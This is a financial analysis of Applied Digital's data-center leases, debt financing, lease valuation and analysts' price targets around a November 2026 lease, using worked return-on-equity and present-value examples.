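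Applied Digital's capital expenditure was about $2.07 billion in the quarter to August 31, according to 24/7 Wall St., and its debt rose from $5.0 billion to $6.4 billion. At that rate of spending, its $2.9 billion of cash would last a little over four months, and the company has to keep some of it for particular projects. It therefore needs new financing regularly.

Equity looks easier to find than debt. JPMorgan's figures leave $1.9 billion to be raised as equity, and a building for the November lease might need another $400 million. If the May balance is close to what Macquarie had invested by then, about $3 billion of its $5 billion was still available, which would cover both. Lenders would still have to provide the $7.8 billion, plus about $1.6 billion for the new building.

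### Cummins's argument, tested on the new lease

Cummins said on CNBC on November 18 that Applied Digital gets yields in the low double digits from its customers and borrows at about 7%. Scott quotes him as saying, "we take the spread in between in locked in contracts".

The spread matters so much because the company puts in only a small part of the money. If *y* is the yield on cost, *d* the share of the cost that the company borrows and *r* the interest rate, the annual return on the equity is:

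$$\text{return on equity} = \frac{y - d \times r}{1 - d}$$

With a yield of 11.5%, 80% debt and 7% interest, the return on equity is 29.5%. At 9.25% interest, it falls to 20.5%. Both returns are attractive, but the formula leaves out overheads and what Macquarie charges for its part of the equity.

Applied Digital has not announced a building cost for the November lease, so testing the argument on that lease requires an estimate. If the rent rises 3% a year, as the lease totals suggest, the first year's rent is about $231 million. Dividing that by an assumed yield of 11.5% gives a cost of about $2.0 billion. This estimate can be checked against other figures for Applied Digital's buildings.

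| Basis for the estimate | Cost per MW | Cost of 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Company's October 2025 estimate for Polaris Forge 2 | $10.0 million | $1.5 billion |
| JPMorgan's funding estimate for three campuses | $12.0 million | $1.8 billion |
| June 2026 notes, if they cover 80% of the cost | $13.3 million | $2.0 billion |
| First-year rent and an 11.5% yield | $13.4 million | $2.0 billion |

The October 2025 estimate for the 300 MW Harwood campus was $3 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock. That now looks too low, because it implies $2.0 billion for the 200 MW that Oracle leases, and the notes for those 200 MW total $2.15 billion before any equity. However, the notes also pay for fees and reserves, so they are an imperfect guide to construction cost. JPMorgan's figure may leave out money the company had already spent. A cost of $1.8 billion to $2.0 billion therefore seems reasonable, and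 the example below uses $2.0 billion.

Yield on cost should use operating income, which is slightly less than rent. In the year to May 2026, Applied Digital spent 9.4% of its base rent on operating costs, property tax and insurance that tenants don't reimburse. Subtracting the same share of $231 million in rent, or $22 million, lowers the yield on a $2.0 billion building from 11.5% to about 10.4%.

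The table shows a full first year with $1.6 billion of debt and $400 million of equity. It assumes Macquarie supplies all the equity at 12%.

| First full year | Debt at 7% | Debt at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $231 million | $231 million |
| Interest | −$112 million | −$148 million |
| **Rent after interest** | **$119 million** | **$83 million** |
| Property costs not paid by the tenant | −$22 million | −$22 million |
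| Macquarie's preferred dividend | −$48 million | −$48 million |
| **Left before overheads, tax and principal** | **$49 million** | **$13 million** |

Cummins's argument holds at 7% interest, though shareholders keep much less than the headline spread. At 9.25%, almost nothing is left. The building's share of head-office costs, excluding stock awards, might take another $11 million, and Macquarie's common units would take part of any remaining profit. Each extra percentage point of interest costs $16 million a year, so the surplus disappears at about 10%. Galaxy Digital, another landlord to CoreWeave, paid 9.875% on $3.5 billion of notes in July, according to Scott.

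Shareholders get more under other assumptions. If Applied Digital provides half of the equity, Macquarie's dividend falls to $24 million, but shareholders then have $200 million of their own money in the building. If the rent is a flat $300 million a year, the surplus rises by $69 million at either interest rate. If the rent starts at $231 million and grows 3% a year, the surplus should grow too, because the interest changes only when Applied Digital refinances or repays the debt.

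Borrowing less would reduce the surplus if Macquarie made up the difference. With 70% debt at 7%, interest would fall to $98 million, but Macquarie's dividend would rise to $72 million, leaving a surplus of $39 million.

The "locked in contracts" Cummins refers to fix only the rent, not Applied Digital's borrowing costs. The company agreed on the rent for the new building in November 2026 but has not yet borrowed most of the money to build it, so shareholders bear the risk that interest rates rise or lenders demand more before it does.

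### Refinancing, overruns and new shares

Applied Digital's notes fall due long before its leases end. If it sold five-year notes for the new building in early 2027, it would have to repay them in early 2032, less than four years after the first halls open. Even four full years of rent would leave about $430 million after property costs and 7% interest, enough to repay 27% of the $1.6 billion debt. The company would have to refinance the rest at whatever rate lenders then demanded.

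More than 80% of the company's debt principal does not fall due until the fiscal year ending May 2031 or later, according to Scott, so the company can argue that this problem is distant. By then many of the buildings should be open, with a decade or more of rent still to come, and lenders usually charge less for a finished building than for a construction site. But about $6.1 billion of the debt falls due close together, with the 9.25% notes due in 2030 and the 6.75% and 7% notes in 2031, so one bad period in the credit market could affect most of the company's debt.

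Applied Digital has also strengthened the security behind the 9.25% notes. CoreWeave reorganized the subsidiary responsible for its existing leases and added guarantees and a $50 million letter of credit. The letter of credit covers less than two months' rent on the 250 MW in service, and CoreWeave's guarantees are worth little if CoreWeave fails. The two companies also have a preliminary agreement to move the third building's lease to a CoreWeave subsidiary once that subsidiary has an investment-grade rating. That prospect may help explain why the June notes pay 7% rather than 9.25%.

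Cost overruns would hurt shareholders more directly. A 10% overrun on the new building would add $200 million to its cost. If Macquarie supplied that money at 12%, the extra dividend would be $24 million a year, about half of the surplus in the 7% example. Cummins replied in July that Applied Digital uses the same core team on every campus and had opened its first 100 MW on schedule. The next 75 MW also opened on time. That record is good, but it covers little capacity compared with the 1,310 MW that the company has leased out and still has to deliver.

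A company can also raise equity by issuing new shares, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. Applied Digital had 224.9 million shares in May 2025 and 297.1 million at the end of August 2026, the later count coming from *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026). An investor who owned 1% of the company at the start and bought no more shares owned 0.76% by the end. Applied Digital sold only some of the new shares for cash. In the year to May 2026, it raised $196 million from selling stock and recorded $220 million of stock-based pay.

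The fall in the share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Raising $400 million at the November 23 closing price of $13.82 would take about 29 million new shares, increasing the share count by almost 10%, compared with about 17 million at the October 7 closing price of $23.81. The Macquarie partnership lets Applied Digital avoid most of this dilution, but the preferred dividend comes out of shareholders' profits every year.

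### Borrowing after the November lease

On the day it announced the lease, Applied Digital also gave a timetable for financing its other campuses. Mohmand expected to complete the remaining project financing for Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027, and for Delta Forge 2 in the second. Three days earlier, as its shares fell 18%, the company had arranged a bridge loan of up to $300 million for Delta Forge 1.

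Worries about credit returned on December 4, when the technology writer Ed Zitron warned that Applied Digital needed to raise $10 billion to build data centers for CoreWeave, and that both companies could collapse if it didn't. The amount is close to JPMorgan's estimate of $9.7 billion, but that estimate is for campuses that JPMorgan says are leased to Meta. Scott points out that the CoreWeave loan behind the warning relates to chips at a Core Scientific campus in Georgia. Applied Digital's shares fell 10.4% that day to $14.49, which Scott attributes largely to a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

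On December 7, an Applied Digital subsidiary proposed to sell $1.49 billion of notes due in 2031 to build 150 MW at Delta Forge 1, half of the capacity leased there, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026). The money would also repay the bridge loan and fund a reserve for future interest. The parent company would guarantee completion of the building, so Applied Digital's shareholders would bear any cost overrun before the noteholders did.

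The filing also names the tenant at Delta Forge 1 as a subsidiary of Meta. Applied Digital has said that the same customer leases Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, so Meta is the hyperscaler with three leases. The filing does not identify the tenant in the November lease.

Applied Digital had not set an interest rate when it proposed $1.49 billion of notes, and the sale may not go ahead. The company didn't disclose in its filing how much of its $300 million bridge loan it had drawn (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived*). If it has drawn the full amount, repaying the loan would leave at most $1.19 billion of the new money for construction, reserves and fees, though the loan may already have paid for some of the work.

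According to MarketBeat, Mohmand has said that lenders generally charge less than 3 percentage points above a benchmark rate for investment-grade tenants and 3.5 to 4.5 points for weaker ones. With a benchmark of about 4%, that means less than 7% for a building leased to Meta. The 6.75% notes for Oracle's campus fit this range, but the 9.25% notes for CoreWeave's campus are above the roughly 7.5% to 8.5% implied for weaker tenants.

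The CoreWeave loan is a more recent guide to the rate Applied Digital might pay. It relies on a contract with Meta, and lenders priced it on December 3 to yield about 7.4%, less than half the roughly 15% yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Moody's rated it Baa1, five steps above CoreWeave. The comparison is imperfect because chips secure that loan, while the Delta Forge 1 notes would finance an unfinished building. If Applied Digital paid 7.4% on its debt for the November lease, the interest in the example would be about $118 million and the surplus about $43 million.

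## What the contracted rent is worth and how analysts valued it

Applied Digital's shares traded at $14.44 on the morning of November 23, valuing the company at about $4.37 billion, roughly a tenth of the more than $41 billion its tenants had committed to pay. The gap may be reasonable, because much of the rent is due in the 2030s and early 2040s, and the company has to finish its buildings and pay its lenders and its partner Macquarie before shareholders receive any of it. On a rough estimate, those costs use up nearly all of the committed rent's present value. The share price therefore depends heavily on whether tenants stay after their base terms end.

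### From $41 billion of rent to a $4.4 billion company

A company's market value, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, covers only the part of the business that belongs to shareholders, so it can fall while contracted revenue grows. In late June, Applied Digital had a market value of $13 billion, according to Scott, and contracted revenue of about $36 billion. By November 23, its contracted revenue had grown by $5.4 billion and its market value had fallen by two thirds.

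To compare rent due in 2040 with a share price today, investors convert it into present value, the amount of money today that they would consider equally good. A payment due in *t* years has a present value of:

$$\text{present value} = \frac{\text{payment}}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *r* is the discount rate, the annual return investors require for waiting and taking the risk. At 10%, $100 due in 15 years is worth about $24 today.

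The same method gives a value for the whole lease book. Scheduled payments on the older leases total $35.7 billion, and the November lease brings the total to $41.1 billion. The schedule gives no yearly amounts after May 2031, so the valuation assumes that payments on the older leases continue at about $2.35 billion a year until the full sum is paid, in about 2042.

| | At an 8% discount rate | At a 10% discount rate |
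|---|---|---|
| Present value of committed rent | $22.5 billion | $19.8 billion |
| Property costs not paid by tenants | −$2.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| Debt at August 31 | −$6.4 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| Outside investors' stake, mostly Macquarie's | −$2.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Construction that still needs funding | −$11.7 billion | −$11.7 billion |
| **Left for shareholders** | **$0.3 billion** | **−$2.2 billion** |

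Discounting alone removes about half of the $41 billion. Construction costs take the largest share of the rest, because most of the money for three campuses and the new building has yet to be spent.

The table leaves out several things that shareholders also own, including the cloud business ChronoScale, the mining sites and any future leases. It excludes $2.9 billion of cash because the company probably needs most of it to finish buildings it has already financed. It also leaves out head-office costs and tax, which would lower the value.

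The biggest omission is renewals. If every renewal option were exercised, the leases would bring in about $100 billion, according to International Business Times. The extra rent would start in the 2040s, so after property costs it is worth only about $9 billion today at an 8% discount rate, or $6 billion at 10%. Including half of it at 8% values the shareholders' stake at $4.7 billion, close to the actual market value, but including all of it at 10% gives only $3.6 billion.

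These figures are rough, and the match at 8% is partly luck. Still, investors who paid $14.44 a share were paying for what might be left after about $20 billion of debt, construction and other claims, rather than getting $41 billion of rent for a tenth of its price. What is left depends mostly on tenants renewing or on the buildings still being valuable in the 2040s.

### What the November lease adds

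For a single lease whose rent rises at a steady rate, there is a shortcut called the growing-annuity formula. If the first year's rent is *F*, the rent grows at rate *g* and the lease lasts *n* years, then:

$$\text{present value} = \frac{F}{r-g}\left[1-\left(\frac{1+g}{1+r}\right)^n\right]$$

The formula assumes that the tenant pays at the end of each year. With first-year rent of $231 million, growth of 3% and an 18-year term, a discount rate of 10% gives:

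$$\frac{\$231\ \text{million}}{0.10-0.03}\left[1-\left(\frac{1.03}{1.10}\right)^{18}\right] \approx \$2.29\ \text{billion}$$

If the building costs $2.0 billion, the lease adds about $290 million in value as of delivery in 2028, or roughly 5% of its $5.4 billion headline value.

At a discount rate of 8%, the rent is worth $2.65 billion, about $650 million more than the building costs. At 12%, the rent is worth $2.0 billion, which only covers the cost of the building, so the lease earns about 12% a year on that cost. The lower two rates are close to what the financing might cost. If lenders provide 80% of the money at 7% and Macquarie provides the rest at 12%, the average rate is 8%. If the lenders charge 9.25%, the average is 9.8%.

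The result depends on several assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them and keeps the others.

| Gain over a $2.0 billion cost | 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base term only, rent rising 3% a year | $0.65 billion | $0.29 billion | None |
| Subtracting property costs of 9.4% of rent | $0.40 billion | $0.07 billion | −$0.19 billion |
| Rent level at $300 million a year | $0.81 billion | $0.46 billion | $0.17 billion |
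| Building worth $1.0 billion after 18 years | $0.90 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Tenant renews for all 15 extra years | $1.65 billion | $0.92 billion | $0.40 billion |

The base case treats nearly all of the rent as operating income, which is reasonable because the tenant reimburses most property costs. Subtracting the costs it doesn't reimburse reduces the rent by less than a tenth but the gain at 10% by about three quarters, because the cost of the building stays the same.

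Renewals make the largest difference, but the tenant decides whether to renew. An investor can't add the last two rows together, because a building the tenant occupies for another 15 years isn't available to sell or lease to somebody else. By 2046 the cooling and electrical equipment may need expensive replacement, and neither row is net of that cost.

The gain is also smaller because Applied Digital will spend the $2.0 billion an average of perhaps nine months before delivery. At 10% a year, spending it that early costs about $150 million, half of the gain in the base case, unless the $2.0 billion already includes interest during construction.

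Applied Digital's market value was about $0.9 billion higher at $14.44 a share than at Friday's close. The gain was $0.7 billion at Monday's close and about $0.2 billion at Tuesday's. The lease could justify nearly all of Monday's closing gain at a discount rate of 8%, but less than half of it at 10% and none at 12%. At 10%, the lease's estimated value is about $0.95 a share, or 8% of Friday's price.

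### How a lease can raise the value of the whole company

A lease can also add value beyond its own building by making lenders and investors more confident in the company. In April, Applied Digital's lease at Delta Forge 1 made possible up to $600 million of further funding, according to Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital's AI Infrastructure Financing Model*. The article said the deal could "reset how the market values a data center platform".

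Cheaper debt is the easiest of these effects to estimate. Applied Digital needs to borrow about $9.4 billion for the three unfunded campuses and the new building. If lenders charged half a percentage point less on all of it because of the November lease, the company would save $47 million a year. Over five years, those savings have a present value of about $180 million, more than half of what the lease itself adds at a 10% discount rate.

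The higher rent could be worth more to the company if later tenants also pay it. On the terms of the June lease, with annual rent starting at $1.38 million per megawatt and rising 2.5% a year for 15 years, the rent from a 150 MW building would be worth about $1.8 billion at a 10% discount rate. That is less than the building's $2.0 billion cost, so the company would need a renewal, a cheaper building or a lower discount rate to make money on it. On the November terms, the rent would be worth about $2.3 billion. Investors have good reason to care about the rent in this lease, because the same terms would add nearly $0.5 billion to the value of the rent from each new building of that size.

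The lease doesn't raise the rent on the 1,410 MW that Applied Digital had already leased out. It also gives the company another building to finance while lenders are nervous, which could raise its borrowing costs. No lender is known to have offered better terms because of the lease.

Small changes in investors' confidence have large effects on Applied Digital's value. Each percentage point on the discount rate changes the present value of all its leases by about $1.25 billion, so a fall of a little over half a point would explain the entire $0.7 billion gain on November 23. Either the new lease or the Nvidia news could have caused such a fall.

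### Analysts' targets before and after the lease

A price target is an analyst's estimate of where a share will trade in about a year. Lucid Capital cut its target for Applied Digital from $83 to $40 on the day of the lease and kept its Buy rating. Roth cut its target from $35 to $28 a day later, although it welcomed the higher rent, Scott reported. Also on November 24, Needham and JonesTrading repeated Buy ratings and targets of $70, according to Moadel. Needham cited the price of $2 million per megawatt in its note.

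Analysts had responded very differently to the June lease, which was about the same size. Needham raised its target from $66 to $83 the next day, according to Bannon (2026), in *Needham & Company LLC Increases Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Price Target to $83.00*. Craig-Hallum raised its target from $75 to $79, according to Lincoln (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Expected to Rise, Craig Hallum Analyst Says*. The new Craig-Hallum target was 90% above the share price, which implies a share price of about $41.50. By late July the average target of 17 firms was $70.56, and only two recommended selling, according to Garza (2026), in *Analysts Set Applied Digital Corporation (NASDAQ:APLD) Target Price at $70.56*.

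Analysts disagreed about the stock in the autumn. Wells Fargo began covering it on September 17 with a $50 target, and its analyst Eric Luebchow named it a "Top Idea", according to Insider Monkey's *Wells Fargo Starts Applied Digital (APLD) at Overweight*. Later that month, Alex Haissl of Rothschild & Co Redburn started coverage with a Neutral rating and a $22 target. Haissl warned that Applied Digital might build late, lack power or fail to turn prospective leases into signed ones. Kevin Dede of JonesTrading set a $70 target, citing the company's move into AI and its investment-grade tenants. StockStory's *Why Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributed a 5.2% fall in the shares to Redburn's caution.

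Rob Brown of Lake Street had the highest of these targets, which he kept at $90 in late October, when the shares had fallen to $18.25, according to Prior's *Analyst Sees 393% Upside In Applied Digital* (2026).

| Firm | Date (2026) | Target | Change | Above the November 24 close of $12.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | September 17 | $50 | New | 309% |
| Redburn | Late September | $22 | New | 80% |
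| Lake Street | Late October | $90 | None | 636% |
| Lucid Capital | November 23 | $40 | Down from $83 | 227% |
| Roth | November 24 | $28 | Down from $35 | 129% |
| Needham | November 24 | $70 | None | 473% |
| JonesTrading | November 24 | $70 | None | 473% |

The highest target is about four times the lowest, so the average is a poor guide to what the shares are worth. The older targets are also out of date. Redburn's was cautious in September, when the shares traded near it, but two months later it was 80% above the share price. Investors may discount even the recent targets, because analysts often work for brokerages that want to sell financing services to the companies they cover.

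### How a target can fall on good news

Analysts often set a price target by forecasting a company's revenue or earnings, multiplying the forecast by a ratio that seems fair for similar companies, and dividing by the number of shares. A new lease raises the forecast, but the target can still go down if the ratio has fallen.

Suppose an analyst expects revenue of $2.0 billion and values the company's 300 million shares at 12 times revenue, which gives a price target of $80 per share. A new lease that adds 5% to the revenue forecast would raise the target to $84. But if similar companies have lost half their value and the analyst now uses a ratio of six, the target would fall to $42 with the lease, compared with $40 without it.

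Something like this probably happened at Lucid. Its 52% target cut matched the percentage fall in Applied Digital's shares between October 7 and November 20, and the lease was a convenient occasion to update a target that was by then far above the share price. Roth's smaller cut of 20% is easier to reconcile with its praise for the rent, because its earlier target of $35 was already much lower than most.

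Analysts who discount future cash flows instead of using a ratio can reach the same result. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 10% cuts the gain from the November lease from $650 million to $290 million. The lease still adds value, but the higher rate lowers the total value of the company's leases by about $2.5 billion.

New shares also lower a target. If the analyst in the example expected 10% more shares, the target of $42 would become about $38.

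### What 4.1 times forward sales means

Applied Digital closed on November 23 at 4.1 times forward sales, compared with an average of 11 times over the previous three years, according to Scott. Forward sales are the revenue analysts expect over the next year, here about $1.0 billion. Weak sales don't explain the lower ratio, because revenue had been growing and had beaten expectations in October.

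But the lower ratio doesn't prove that the shares were cheap. For most of those three years, Applied Digital had little revenue and investors were buying the shares for leases they hoped it would sign, so the price was high relative to sales. As the buildings open and sales grow, the ratio should fall even if the share price doesn't.

The ratio also leaves out debt. Adding Applied Digital's debt and the outside investors' stake to its market value, then subtracting its cash, gives about $9.7 billion, or 9.5 times forward sales. Nearly all of the company's debt comes from three note issues since November 2025, so this adjustment would have mattered much less for most of the three-year period. The lower ratio therefore partly reflects shareholders' smaller claim on each dollar of sales.

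A ratio based on total sales also counts revenue from temporary fit-out work the same as long-term rent, although a dollar of rent should be valued much more highly. Fit-out work made up 54% of revenue in the quarter to August 31.

Lucid's $40 target depends both on rent arriving on time and on investors valuing the company at a higher multiple of its revenue. Scott argues that it depends mainly on the rent, because it would value the company at only about six times expected revenue for the year to May 2028. Analysts expect revenue of about $2.0 billion that year. If the multiple stayed at 4.1 and the number of shares didn't change, the share price would be about $27, close to Roth's target. Reaching $40 would require the multiple to rise by almost half, at a time when the company will have much more debt.

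The November lease contributes almost nothing to either calculation, because its first halls are not due to open until the first half of 2028.

### Why investors disagreed about the price

The favorable view rests on rent that tenants have already agreed to pay. Prior reported in mid-November that minimum rent of $1.58 billion is due in the year to May 2028, about 80% of the revenue analysts expect. Investors value Applied Digital at about twice that year's expected revenue, and few companies with a similar valuation have contracts for most of their revenue. Prior concluded that the market was pricing in more risk than the leases justified, since the fall in AI stocks hadn't changed the rent due.

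Skeptics reply that a signed lease doesn't guarantee the building will be finished. The 250 MW in service should bring in about $467 million a year, or 30% of that $1.58 billion. The other 70% depends on Applied Digital opening several more buildings roughly on schedule, which is the execution risk that Redburn described.

Analysts also disagree about the losses. Zacks, a research firm that ranks stocks largely by changes in analysts' earnings forecasts, rated the shares "Strong Sell" in June. An article on November 9 gave them the same rating, as losses deepened and earnings forecasts fell sharply, according to Prior. Analysts now expect losses through the year to May 2029.

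An investor who likes the company can answer that losses are normal for a landlord during construction, because it pays interest and overheads before it collects rent. The losses also include depreciation, a yearly charge for wear on the buildings that uses no cash. This is a fair reply to the rating, which reflects recent forecasts and isn't meant to value leases that run into the 2040s. It is a weaker reply to the worry about cash, since a company that spends more than it earns for three more years has to keep raising money on whatever terms it can get.

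The two sides differ most over that need for money. Moadel argued that a return to $20 would take more hyperscaler leases and good execution, and that about $6 billion of debt and new share issues could hold the price down. More leases help only if each one earns more than its financing costs. At 8%, the November lease does so comfortably. At 10%, the result depends on property costs and the final construction bill, and to consider the lease a good deal, an investor has to count on rent after 2046, which no tenant has agreed to pay.
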